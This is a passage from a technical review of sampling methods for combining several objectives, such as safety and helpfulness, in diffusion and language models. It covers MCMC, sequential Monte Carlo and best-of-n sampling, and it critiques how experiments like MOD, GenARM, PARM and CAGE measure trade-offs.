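On a benchmark of 3,443 harmful prompts, this reduced the harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8%, and on another from 15.7% to 9.8%. Image quality on harmless prompts was almost unchanged. With the synonym list, the rate on the first benchmark fell only from 14.8% to 10.6%, so part of the gain depends on how badly the original list works.

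In another test, GPT-4o chose one category from the prompt before generation began. This gave 12.3% on the first benchmark, close to the result of choosing at every step, but 20.1% on the second, worse than merging all the keywords. Choosing again as the image develops therefore seems useful when the prompt doesn't clearly reveal the danger.

Computing seven directions raised the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. Xiang and colleagues also accept that the method may change the content of images from harmful prompts more than the original method does. More fundamentally, the method is no longer designed to satisfy every requirement at once. If an image is becoming both violent and sexual, each step corrects only one of the two. The steps may alternate between them, but nothing ensures that both get enough correction, and the resulting distribution isn't the product of all the safety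 factors.

This is a reasonable trade-off for categories of harm, because most prompts risk only one or two of them. It would work less well for safety, helpfulness and style, since all three apply to every response. If a chatbot followed only the safety term whenever a question looked risky, nothing would correct it towards helpfulness on the questions where a careful answer is hardest to write.

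## Sampling methods that correct the error, and their cost

Premise 4 can hold even when the summed terms are wrong during generation, if the sampler uses extra computation to correct for them. Researchers have proved that several such samplers reach the product distribution, but only with an unlimited number of steps or samples. Developers have limited computation, so in practice it matters how close a sampler gets within that limit.

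### Repeated moves at each noise level

Du and colleagues make the sampler follow the path of distributions that the summed scores actually describe, the products of the noised models, which ends at the target. Their method, *annealed Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), has three steps:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. At the current noise level, move the sample several times, using a rule that leaves that level's product distribution unchanged.
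3. Lower the noise a little and repeat until none is left.

The simplest rule is a Langevin step, which adds a multiple of the score and some fresh noise:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \tfrac{h}{2}\,\text{summed score}(x) + \sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon$$

This is exact only if the step size h shrinks towards zero while the number of moves grows. In the earlier example of two bell curves whose product has variance 0.5, Langevin steps at the last noise level settle at a variance of 0.53 if h is 0.1 and at 0.67 if h is 0.5. Smaller steps reduce this bias, but the sampler needs more of them to cover the same distance.

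A Metropolis–Hastings test removes the bias. The sampler treats each move from x to x′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')\,k(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,k(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where p is the distribution at that noise level and k(x′|x) is the probability density of proposing x′ from x. If the sampler rejects the proposal, it stays at x. With enough moves it then reaches the right distribution at any reasonable step size. The test needs only a ratio of probabilities, so Z cancels, but an ordinary diffusion model supplies scores and no probabilities. Du and colleagues therefore trained models that output an *energy*, which gives the log-probability up to a constant. This doubles the memory and computation.

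The best sampler tested was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the sample a random momentum and follows the resulting motion for several steps before proposing a move. The first two columns below are for ordinary score models, and the last is for an energy model.

| Test | Usual sampler | HMC, no acceptance test | HMC with acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional product, log-likelihood | −6.47 | 2.40 | 2.72 |
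| One shape in the right place (%) | 70.8 | 79.1 | 91.6 |
| Five shapes in the right places (%) | 57.4 | 62.3 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet pictures of the right class (%) | 18.6 | 89.9 | 94.6 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the sampler caused the error. Running the usual sampler with as many steps as the MCMC methods raised the log-likelihood only to −2.92, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The shape results are harder to interpret, because HMC improved the result by about 21 points even with one shape, when there is nothing to combine and the usual sampler has the right scores. Much of the gain with five shapes may therefore come from correcting errors other than those caused by combining.

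Sjöberg and colleagues run the acceptance test without an energy model. The difference in log-probability between two points equals the score integrated along any path between them, so they evaluate the score at a few points on a path and estimate the integral. The estimate would be exact if the network's output were the gradient of some function and there were no numerical error. In practice, the output is only approximately a gradient, so the estimate depends slightly on the path.

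In a two-dimensional test like that of Du and colleagues, this method reduced an error measure from the usual sampler's 26.9 to 3.1, about the same as an energy model's 3.3. It took 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.1 for the usual sampler and 21 for HMC with the energy model.

The results on images were more mixed. With a widely used pre-trained ImageNet model, HMC left accuracy at 50% but improved a standard measure of image quality from 14.5 to 11.6 (lower is better). Du and colleagues had reported that accuracy rose from 19% to 90%, with a weaker starting point and different settings. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the sampler accepted only about 5% of HMC proposals. With two proposals at each of 1,000 noise levels, that is roughly 100 accepted moves per image, or one for every ten levels, whereas the proof assumes many at every level.

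MCMC also makes local moves, so it can get stuck in one mode when the best outputs are in another. It may fail if the path of distributions changes abruptly between noise levels, as may have happened for yellow and red objects. More moves do not help if the scores are wrong.

*TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises samplers that combine noised models for following a different distribution from the noised target. The criticism is fair for ordinary denoising, but annealed MCMC only needs its sequence of distributions to end at the target. The paper's own remedy scores a single predicted endpoint, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the target either.

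### Weighting a batch of images

Another approach lets the sampler make its usual error and keeps a record of it. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, generate a batch of images with the summed scores and give each a running weight. For the plain product of two models with scores s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, lowering the noise variance by a small amount δ changes an image's log-weight by

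$$\delta\,\big(s_1 \cdot s_2\big)$$

where the dot product multiplies the two scores coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The software then resamples the batch, copying images with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

For the two bell curves centred on a and −a, the dot product of their scores is (x² − a²)/(1 + v)², where v is the noise variance. The a² term is the same for every sample, so it cancels. The x² term gives more weight to samples far from the centre, which restores the spread that summing the scores wrongly removed. The weights raise the final variance of the sampler with fresh noise from about 0.33 to the correct 0.5.

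For guidance with weight λ, the log-weight grows by ½λ(λ − 1)δ times the squared difference between the scores with and without the label. This term has the same form as the penalty that Jiang and Ma derived for the deterministic sampler, but the opposite sign.

The weights take little extra computation because the sampler has already computed these scores. Most of the added computation comes from running a batch of images in parallel. The method is exact only with exact scores, very small steps and an unlimited number of images in the batch.

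Skreta and colleagues tested the correction on SDXL with eight difficult prompts, each asking for two objects in two different colours. Ordinary guidance scored 0.16 on an automatic check of objects and colours, and the corrected version scored 0.27. But after repeated resampling, the images in a batch were nearly identical, because a few had almost all the weight. They therefore ran a batch of 64 to get one image. To get more variety, they also tried shrinking the log-weights and resampling only during part of the process, which scored 0.28 but gives up the guarantee. The baseline images did not get 64 attempts each, so these results do not show whether the weights work better than choosing the best of 64 ordinary images.

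A drug design test is closer to combining objectives. Skreta and colleagues multiplied two models to design molecules that bind to two proteins at once, for 14 protein pairs. The score below is the product of the two predicted binding strengths, and higher is better.

| Exponent on both models | Summed scores only | With weights | Variety, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 0.89 → 0.85 |
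| 2 | 68.1 | 75.5 | 0.88 → 0.81 |

With the exponents set to 1, the correction made almost no difference to binding. With the exponents set to 2, it helped more but somewhat reduced variety. Doubling the exponents improved binding only when the weights corrected the sampler. The scores varied widely between proteins, with standard deviations above 18, so the averages are only a rough guide.

### Sequential Monte Carlo for language models

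Sequential Monte Carlo applies the same idea to text. Loula and colleagues grow N partial responses together, starting with equal weights, and repeat three steps until all of them are finished:

1. *Extend.* Add a token to each partial response, using the ordinary token-level rule.
2. *Reweight.* Multiply its weight by S, the sum that the token-level rule divided by when it rescaled. If some score is too slow to compute for every candidate token, compute it once for the extended text and multiply the weight by the ratio of the new score to the old one.
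3. *Resample.* Draw N partial responses from the current ones in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and make the weights equal again.

In practice they resample only when a few partial responses hold most of the weight, because resampling discards variety.

In the earlier example, suppose that five of ten partial responses start with opening A and five with opening B. After the next token, each A response has weight 0.6 and each B response has weight 1, so A has the correct 37.5% of the total weight.

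As N grows, the weighted collection converges to the response-level target as long as the scores for finished text are right, whatever scores the developer uses for unfinished text. Bad scores for unfinished text make sampling less efficient but don't change the target. A developer can therefore keep adding separate safety and helpfulness terms during generation and correct the result at the end.

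In the earlier example with the two medicines, 53% of responses sampled with the summed terms begin with the opening that leads only to blunt answers and refusals. Once a response is finished, the software replaces the summed estimate with the true combined factor. A response with the bad opening gets a weight of 1 ÷ 4.52, or 0.22, while a careful answer keeps a weight of 1. The bad opening ends up with 20% of the total weight, as in the target.

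When both objectives' weights are doubled, 80% of responses sampled from the summed terms begin with the bad opening. With ten partial responses, all ten begin that way about 11% of the time. Reweighting can't produce a careful answer in those cases, because none of the ten has a careful opening.

Loula and colleagues used ten partial responses in four domains. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for molecules, where it gives a drug-likeness score out of 100.

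| Task | Token-level rule | Weights, no resampling | Weights and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planner's goal | 8.6 | 25.7 | 41.9 |
| Designing molecules | 18.9 | 40.4 | 57.7 |
| Data-science code | 21.3 | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| Database queries | 55.9 | 61.8 | 62.0 |

The first column shows results from masking tokens that break the required grammar, except for data-science code, where it shows the plain base model. The methods in the other columns also use slower checks, such as running unfinished code to look for errors, and much of the improvement comes from these checks. Adding only the weights S to the token-level rule raised the score from 55.9 to 59.7 for database queries and from 18.9 to 22.8 for molecules, and left the score for goal inference about the same. Loula and colleagues suggest that the token-level error may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

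Resampling used computation more efficiently. In three of the four domains, five partial responses with resampling did at least as well as fifty without it. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but running ten responses also takes roughly ten times as much language model computation. The benefit depends on identifying promising partial responses early. If a safety problem appears only in the last sentence and the partial scores do not predict it, resampling cannot select against it until then.

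### Revising whole responses

A sampler can also avoid partial rewards altogether. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduce QAlign, which applies MCMC to finished responses. It starts with any response from the base model, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Keep everything before that position and have the base model write a new ending.
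3. Score the new response and accept it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \exp\left(\frac{R(\text{new}) - R(\text{old})}{\beta}\right) \times \frac{\text{length of old}}{\text{length of new}}\right)$$

The base model's probabilities cancel because the same model writes the new endings. The length ratio accounts for longer responses having more positions to pick. A developer therefore only needs to be able to generate text and have a reward for finished responses, so the method would work with a closed model whose probabilities are unavailable.

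R can be the weighted sum of any number of rewards. Every objective scores the same finished response, so no covariance is missing and no look-ahead needs estimating. In the four-response example, the combined factor is 6 for the careful answer and 2 for the refusal. If the two responses are equally long, the chain always accepts a proposed move from the refusal to the careful answer, and accepts the reverse move a third of the time.

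QAlign converges to the product distribution from any starting response as the number of steps grows, but this may take many steps. The chain can change the opening of a response only by picking an early position. In a 500-token response, it picks one of the first five tokens once in 100 steps on average, and may then reject the result. The steps also have to run in order, whereas a developer can generate independent responses in parallel.

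Faria and Smith generated 1,024 responses per question with an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5 |
| Vote weighted by exponentiated reward | 59.2 |
| Plain majority vote | 62.3 |
| QAlign, then majority vote | 67.1 |
| Model retrained on preferences, then majority vote | 65.6 |

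On every benchmark, QAlign beat the other methods that used the same model. But it used only one reward, and the final answer was the most common one in the chain (or, for open-ended tasks, the one most similar to the rest). Higher accuracy after a vote is indirect evidence that the samples followed the target, and it doesn't show whether a chain of this length could balance several objectives.

### Best-of-n and a softer version

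Best-of-n samples from a distribution that changes with n. As n grows, it approaches always returning the response with the highest reward, as this calculation for the four-response example shows.

| Response | Target | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful full answer | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Refusal | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Blunt full answer | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Joke | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

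Best of 4 happens to come fairly close here, but changing n is like changing β. Under strong assumptions about how rewards are distributed, Faria and Smith show that best-of-n resembles a product distribution whose strength grows roughly as the square root of log n. If the reward model is imperfect, using more computation can therefore make the answers worse. In their tests on school mathematics, the error rate of best-of-n fell at first and then rose as computation increased.

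Best-of-n sampling can drift only a limited distance from the base model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. For n = 16, the bound is 1.8 nats (units of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses.

A small change gives best-of-n a fixed target. Instead of keeping the top response, the software picks one of the n at random, with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this converges to the product distribution. For rewards between 0 and some maximum, the average reward falls short of the target's by at most a fraction

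$$\frac{M}{M + n}, \qquad M = \frac{\text{largest possible factor}}{\text{average factor under the base model}} - 1$$

M can grow quickly as objectives are added. Suppose the objectives are independent and each one's factor ranges from 1 to 20 and averages 2. For one objective, M is 9, and 81 responses guarantee a shortfall of at most 10%. For three objectives, the largest combined factor is 8,000 and the average is 8, so M is 999 and the same guarantee requires about 9,000 responses.

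### The number of samples needed

Drawing from one distribution and reweighting to match another is called *importance sampling*. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, in fairly general settings, the number of samples it needs is approximately

$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{proposal})\big)$$

The proposal is the distribution that supplies the samples, such as the base model. At 10 nats, the formula gives about 22,000 samples.

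When objectives concern independent parts of the output, their divergences add, so the required sample sizes multiply. If each objective alone moves the target 3 nats from the base model, one objective needs about 20 samples and three need about 8,100. Divergence also grows with the length of the output. A target that differs from the base model by 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats away after 200 tokens. After 400 tokens it is 20 nats away, which would take 485 million samples.

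These numbers are accurate only on a logarithmic scale. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the full theorem, which bounds the average relative error when the number of samples is exp(KL + t). One part of the bound is exp(−t/4), so reducing it to 10% takes 10,000 times exp(KL) samples. The other part depends on how much the logarithm of the probability ratio varies between samples from the target. If it varies a lot, there is no sharp threshold in the number of samples.

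Correction terms reduce the number of samples needed by bringing the proposal closer to the target. They can do this even when they don't add up exactly, provided that weights correct the remaining error. Resampling helps by dividing the divergence into smaller pieces. Ten nats spread over 20 steps is half a nat per step, which takes very few samples if each step is considered on its own. But errors accumulate across steps, and a sampler cannot recover the right opening once it has discarded it.

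### When no fast sampler exists

Sometimes the target itself is hard to sample from. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) studied which rewards allow a fast sampler for every base model, assuming exact scores and outputs of bounded size. Each "no" below holds unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

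| Reward | Fast sampler for every base model? |
|---|---|
| Linear | Yes |
| Positive quadratic in a few directions | Yes |
| Positive quadratic in many directions | No |
| Negative quadratic in one direction | No |

A linear reward has the form v·x, a weighted sum of the numbers in the output. Its exact correction is simple. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a base score s, the target's score is

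$$v + s(x + \sigma^2 v)$$

The sampler evaluates the ordinary network at a shifted point and adds v, so it needs no look-ahead average.

A positive quadratic reward such as ½(u·x)² favours outputs that are far from zero along the direction u, on either side. Because exp(t²/2) is the average of exp(zt) when z has a standard normal distribution, the target is a mixture of targets with linear rewards, one for each z. The sampler estimates the probability of each z on a grid, draws a z, and samples with the reward z(u·x). With 20 grid points per direction, one direction needs 20 estimates, three need 8,000 and ten need about 10 trillion. In a later paper, Moitra and colleagues extended this to other convex rewards that depend on a few directions, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of directions.

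A negative quadratic reward favours outputs with a particular value along a direction. To show that sampling with such a reward can be hard, Moitra and colleagues used the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. The base model assigns each number to a group by fair coin flip, and the reward penalises the square of the difference between the totals. If an equal split exists, over 99% of the target distribution's probability is on such splits, so a fast sampler would find one. Sampling is hard here even though the base model is trivial and its scores are exact.

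### What hardness means for sums of rewards

The sum of linear rewards is also linear, so any number of them can be combined with little extra computation. But the developer has to add the rewards before computing the correction. For two rewards, the combined score is v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> + s(x + σ²(v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>)), which shifts the network's input once, by both vectors. Computing the two corrections separately and adding them shifts the input by each vector on its own, which generally gives a different answer unless the score is a straight-line function, as it is for a bell curve.

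Positive quadratic rewards are harder to combine. Any positive quadratic reward in many directions is a sum of positive quadratic rewards in one direction each. Each of these has a fast sampler on its own, but sampling from the sum can be intractable, so having a fast sampler for every objective doesn't guarantee a fast one for their combination.

A negative weight can also make an easy reward hard, because it turns a positive quadratic into a negative one. Requiring a specific value, such as a certain brightness, or requiring two scores to be equal can have the same effect.

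These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for *every* base model and reward, but a fast method could still work on most of the cases developers meet. Partition is hard only when the numbers are very large, which requires an enormously strong reward. Moitra and colleagues do not rule out a sampler whose running time grows as a power of the reward's strength. Sampling is also easy when the base model follows a bell curve and the reward is a negative quadratic, because the target is another bell curve.

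For an ordinary prompt, the more useful measure is how often the base model already produces a good response. If 5% of its answers are both safe and helpful, a developer who checks finished answers needs 20 attempts on average to find one, however hard the general problem is. If only one answer in a million is good, a sample of 100 will probably contain none. The weights of those 100 may still look evenly spread, because the answers that should have had nearly all the weight never appeared.

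## What multi-objective alignment experiments show

Experiments on combining objectives in language models mostly test whether a user can trade one objective against another at sampling time. They measure average rewards, usually for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and the reported trade-offs are generally better for newer methods. But average rewards are weak evidence about the product distribution, because they don't measure how far the outputs have moved from the base model.

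### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues published multi-objective decoding (MOD) in 2024, and later papers often use it as a baseline. It needs one tuned model per objective and weights that sum to one. With such weights, the geometric mean of the models is the right target for whole responses. At every step, MOD computes the token-level product and takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. To justify this, Shi and colleagues replace sampling from the target with a search for the most probable response under the base model among those whose weighted reward passes a threshold. Choosing one token at a time only approximates that search, which they list as a limitation.

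The helpful-assistant experiment started with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations. Reinforcement learning then produced three versions of this model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The experiment compared MOD with two baselines. *Rewarded soups* averages the parameters of the three networks, using the user's weights, and runs the merged network. *Retraining* repeats the reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards for each weighting.

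Sampling with rewarded soups takes less compute than with MOD, which runs all three networks at every step. But averaging parameters is not guaranteed to work in general. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues flipped the signs of two matrices in each of a model's last two layers. The flips cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same, but the merged network became noticeably worse.

With two objectives, MOD gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups for all three pairs, but retraining beat MOD on the pair of harmlessness and humour. With three equally weighted objectives, MOD's average reward was 0.44 and that of rewarded soups was 0.39. This is the 12.8% gain in the paper's abstract, and it applies only to equal weights. Rewarded soups scored higher at three of the ten mixed weightings tested. Even at equal weights, the lowest average reward for any single objective was higher with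 rewarded soups (0.22, for harmlessness) than with MOD (0.15, for helpfulness).

The next table adds a comparison calculated from the published scores. Its last column gives the weighted reward of the best of the three tuned models when used alone.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
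| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |

At all ten mixed weightings, one of the single-objective models has a higher weighted reward than either combination. A user who cared only about weighted reward would do best to use a single model.

This doesn't show that MOD fails. The product distribution balances reward against drift from the base model, and combining models that change the base model in different ways reduces drift. The humour model may have reached 0.66 by drifting much further. Checking this would require measuring the KL divergence, which Shi and colleagues say they could not do because MOD "does not yield a sampling policy". It returns one response per prompt, so there is no distribution to compare with the base model's. They show example responses instead. Drawing each token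 at random from the same product would give a distribution whose drift is easy to estimate.

Without that measurement, the comparison with retraining is also hard to interpret. On a summarisation task, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than retraining. Perfect retraining would reach the best possible balance of reward and drift, so either the retraining fell short of that balance or MOD drifted further.

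There is stronger evidence that the weights give users some control. Shi and colleagues combined two versions of Alpaca-7B and gave the harmlessness version a negative weight. As that weight went from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.3 to −14.9, and the responses stayed fluent. Rewarded soups only repeated the word "Start" once the weight reached −2.

They also combined a coding model with two general assistants. Equal weights gave 22.0% on a coding test, worse than any of the three models alone. A weight of 0.75 on the coding model gave 45.1%, better than all three. Results depend heavily on the weights, so a developer may have to search for good ones.

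### Measuring a set of trade-offs

Later papers summarise a method's results with two numbers. The experimenter runs the method at several weightings and averages each reward over the test prompts, which gives one point per weighting. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region containing every point that is better than a fixed reference point on each objective and that at least one of the method's points equals or beats on every objective. With two objectives, this is an area. The *mean inner product* is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its requested weight, averaged over the weightings.

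Suppose a user asks for helpfulness only, then for equal weight on both helpfulness and harmlessness, then for harmlessness only. The table gives (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores for three hypothetical methods.

| Method | Scores at the three weightings | Hypervolume, reference (0, 0) | Hypervolume, reference (−10, −10) | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4) | 11 | 191 | 3.67 |
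| B | (4, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) | 7 | 187 | 3.50 |
| C | (1, 4), (3, 3), (4, 1) | 11 | 191 | 1.67 |

Method C does the opposite of what the user asks, but its hypervolume is as high as Method A's, so the problem shows up only in the inner product. Method B has no balanced setting, and this does show up in its hypervolume.

A's percentage lead over B depends on the reference point, and is 57% with the first and 2% with the second. Percentage gains in the inner product have the same weakness, because adding a constant to every reward also adds that constant to it. Both measures can rank methods within one experiment, but a percentage gain in either doesn't show how much better the responses are.

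### From separate reward models to a single one

MOD requires tuning the language model, whereas *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) keeps it frozen and trains only separate token-level reward models. Each reward model is itself a language model, and a response's reward is its log-probability under that model. Training raises this reward for the preferred response in each labelled pair. During generation, each reward model therefore adds one factor to the token-level product, and the user's weight sets that factor's exponent. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be written as such a log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof concerns whole responses, so the token-level error remains even if every reward model is perfect.

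The GenARM experiments tested helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B as the base model. The training data were 10,000 response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the more helpful and the safer response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with the base model's on 500 prompts. GenARM gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups and about the same as retraining.

One prompt asked how to post tweets that look as if they come from the president. A model trained for helpfulness explained how, and one trained for harmlessness refused. With equal weights on the two objectives, GenARM advised against it and suggested a parody account. However, to cover the full range of trade-offs, Xu and colleagues had to let the harmlessness coefficient reach 5, while the helpfulness coefficient reached only 1.

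In PARM, Lin and colleagues replace the separate reward models with one that takes the user's weights as an input, arguing that separately trained reward models may conflict when combined. In each training step, they draw random weights, compute the usual preference loss for each objective, and minimise the weighted sum. The base model then needs only one correction term, which also makes generation faster.

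*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) goes further and shares all of the reward model's trained parameters across objectives. The user's weights for the objectives rescale and shift the network's internal features. Training also uses an overall label for each pair of responses, marking the one with the higher weighted score.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, return to separate reward models but combine them differently. Their method, CAGE, treats each objective as a player in a game. Each player sets how hard to push on every candidate token, up to its full weighted reward, and incurs a penalty for pushing. CAGE solves for the game's equilibrium at each step.

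All three papers tested helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca-7B with the same dataset and scored the responses with the two Beaver reward models. The table gives hypervolume first, then mean inner product. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | PARM experiment | UniARM experiment | CAGE experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 / 1.40 | 68.5 / 1.61 | – |
| MOD | 90.0 / 2.15 | 88.7 / 2.36 | 114.1 / 0.51 |
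| GenARM | 99.3 / 0.80 | 97.7 / 1.78 | 110.7 / 0.51 |
| PARM | 113.4 / 2.59 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 102.6 / 0.50 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2 / 3.58 | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 261.3 / 0.80 |

UniARM's hypervolume is 18.5% higher than PARM's. The older methods rank in the same order by hypervolume in the first two experiments, but GenARM's inner product more than doubled, from 0.80 in the first to 1.78 in the second, a larger change than UniARM's lead over PARM.

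The order of MOD, GenARM and PARM reverses in the third experiment. One reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues describe their MOD baseline as combining models "in parameter space", which is how rewarded soups works.

Results with humour as a third objective are also uneven. Lin and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, and PARM's hypervolume was 85% higher than GenARM's (82.1 against 44.4). The UniARM experiment steered Tulu-2-13B with 7-billion-parameter reward models. There, PARM led GenARM by 22%, and UniARM led PARM by 5.4%. With two objectives, CAGE more than doubled the hypervolume of every baseline, but with three it barely beat GenARM (7.26 against 7.17). Its gains were mainly in trade-offs that involved helpfulness.

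### Possible reasons for the advantage of joint training

PARM's results fit the theory that separate terms interfere with each other, because a single reward model can learn which tokens lead to responses that do well on all the objectives. This removes the error from combining the objectives, but not the similar error from combining the reward model with the base model.

The results could have other explanations, and variants tested in the papers suggest that network design matters a lot. With an older design for adapting the network to the user's weights, a jointly trained model had a hypervolume of 101.8, only slightly above GenARM's 99.3. PARM's design raised it to 113.4. A stripped-down version of UniARM, also jointly trained, had a hypervolume of 99.5, compared with 97.7 for GenARM. Joint training alone therefore added only about two points, and better designs added the rest. Joint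 training had a clearer effect on the inner product, which rose from 0.80 to 1.62 in the first case and from 1.78 to 2.20 in the second.

Lin and colleagues also trained PARM for longer in the two-objective test, with two passes through the data compared with one for GenARM's reward models. In the test with humour, both had one pass and PARM's lead was much larger, so extra training can't explain that lead.

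PARM and GenARM also have different targets, even with the same weights and unlimited data. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 99% of the time on safety and 30% of the time on helpfulness, and each objective has weight ½. GenARM averages the two rewards, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies an 87% preference for A. PARM's training loss is lowest at 64.5%, the average of the two percentages. A very strong preference on one objective therefore has less influence in PARM than in a weighted sum of rewards. PARM's higher hypervolume may come partly from combining the objectives differently, and not from sampling the same target more accurately.

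The closest thing to a direct test is a variant called CAGE+, which computes each objective's term separately from a jointly trained reward model like PARM's and combines the terms with CAGE's game. Its hypervolume was 176.6, compared with 102.6 for PARM's single joint term and 261.3 for CAGE with separately trained models. In this setting, separate terms scored higher than a joint term, and higher still when their models were trained separately. Because the combination rule also changed, the result doesn't rule out interference between plain summed terms, but it does show that joint training is not the only remedy.

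Joint training can also cause interference. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The mixed models often performed much worse than the corresponding single-objective models. The objectives also overlapped unexpectedly, with models trained on harmlessness outperforming those trained on helpfulness on tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful.

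*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports a related problem when developers retrain the language model itself. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, one objective could peak and then get worse while another kept improving. This happened in Qwen3-8B-Base and in smaller models.

### What a better frontier leaves untested

A method can improve its Pareto frontier by moving away from the product distribution. In the four-response example, the target had an average weighted reward of 1.12, while always giving the careful answer averaged 1.79. A perfect sampler would therefore score lower, on any measure based only on average reward, than one that had collapsed onto that single response.

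Chen and colleagues prove that CAGE's equilibrium maximises the weighted reward minus two penalties. One is the usual drift penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and the other discourages pushing any token's probability too far down. This goal differs from the one behind the product distribution, so CAGE's large lead in hypervolume is not evidence that it samples the product more accurately. The strength of steering may also have differed, since CAGE's drift setting was 0.1 and the original PARM experiments used 1.

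Averages also do not show whether the *same* responses do well on every objective. An average of (3, 3) for helpfulness and harmlessness could mean that every response scores 3 on both, or that half score (6, 0) and half score (0, 6). A mixture of two specialised models would produce the second case. Hypervolume and the mean inner product do not distinguish the two cases, but the worst-case measure that Son and colleagues used for RMOD would, because it takes the lowest reward of each response.

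The rewards are another weak point. Shi and colleagues used the same reward models to train the assistants and to score them, so exploiting a flaw in those models would raise an assistant's score. The humour score is especially doubtful. It comes from a classifier that separates humorous from non-humorous text, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which still uses it, notes that it favours brief, casual replies. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the model tuned for humour was asked what two-factor authentication is and how it can help, and it replied, "What do you mean by two factor authentication?"

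The harmlessness model scored 0.61 on humour without any training for it, while the helpfulness model scored −0.44. Short refusals may explain the difference. If so, MOD's shortfall when combining harmlessness with humour may have little to do with how funny its responses are.

Apparent conflicts between objectives can also come from the scoring. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models on pairs of objectives at several weightings. With GPT-4-labelled data, every trained model scored lower than the starting model on the second objective, such as honesty or truthfulness. But these models also wrote very long, repetitive responses of up to about 970 words. Blocking repetition during generation made the responses about half as long and raised the scores on both objectives by 0.10 to 0.15, where typical scores in their other tests were around 0.6 to 0.7. Much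 of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the repetitive writing. Tsoi and Dönmez also found that merging two neighbouring models' parameters did not reliably match training a model at the desired weighting.

Experimenters could test the product distribution more directly by sampling many responses from each method, estimating the KL divergence from the base model, and plotting it against the weighted reward. For short responses, they could also reweight a large sample from the base model and compare the results. Chan et al. and Loula et al. estimated closeness to the target, but on tasks such as writing database queries, not on safety and helpfulness.

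### Newer models and more objectives

The main experiments use old and mostly small models. Alpaca, Llama 2 and Tulu 2 all date from 2023, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers in the tests with humour build on GPT-2, from 2019. The largest base model in these comparisons is a version of Alpaca with 65 billion parameters.

The choice of base model can matter as much as the method. In the CAGE experiment, replacing Alpaca-7B with Alpaca-65B raised GenARM's hypervolume from 110.7 to 262.2, about the same gain as switching from GenARM to CAGE on the smaller model. A stronger base model may more often write answers that are both safe and useful, leaving the combination rule less conflict to resolve.

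Work from late 2026 only partly fills this gap. Tsoi and Dönmez still used Llama-2-7B and Alpaca-7B. Karmakar and colleagues tested three objectives on Qwen2.5-7B, but their method, Swiss-Knife, doesn't add correction terms. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and reports the best results on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in five runs on each model. Its method intervenes on the parts of the network it links to each value, so these results don't test summed correction terms either. Whether adding separate terms for three objectives works well on a large current model remains open.
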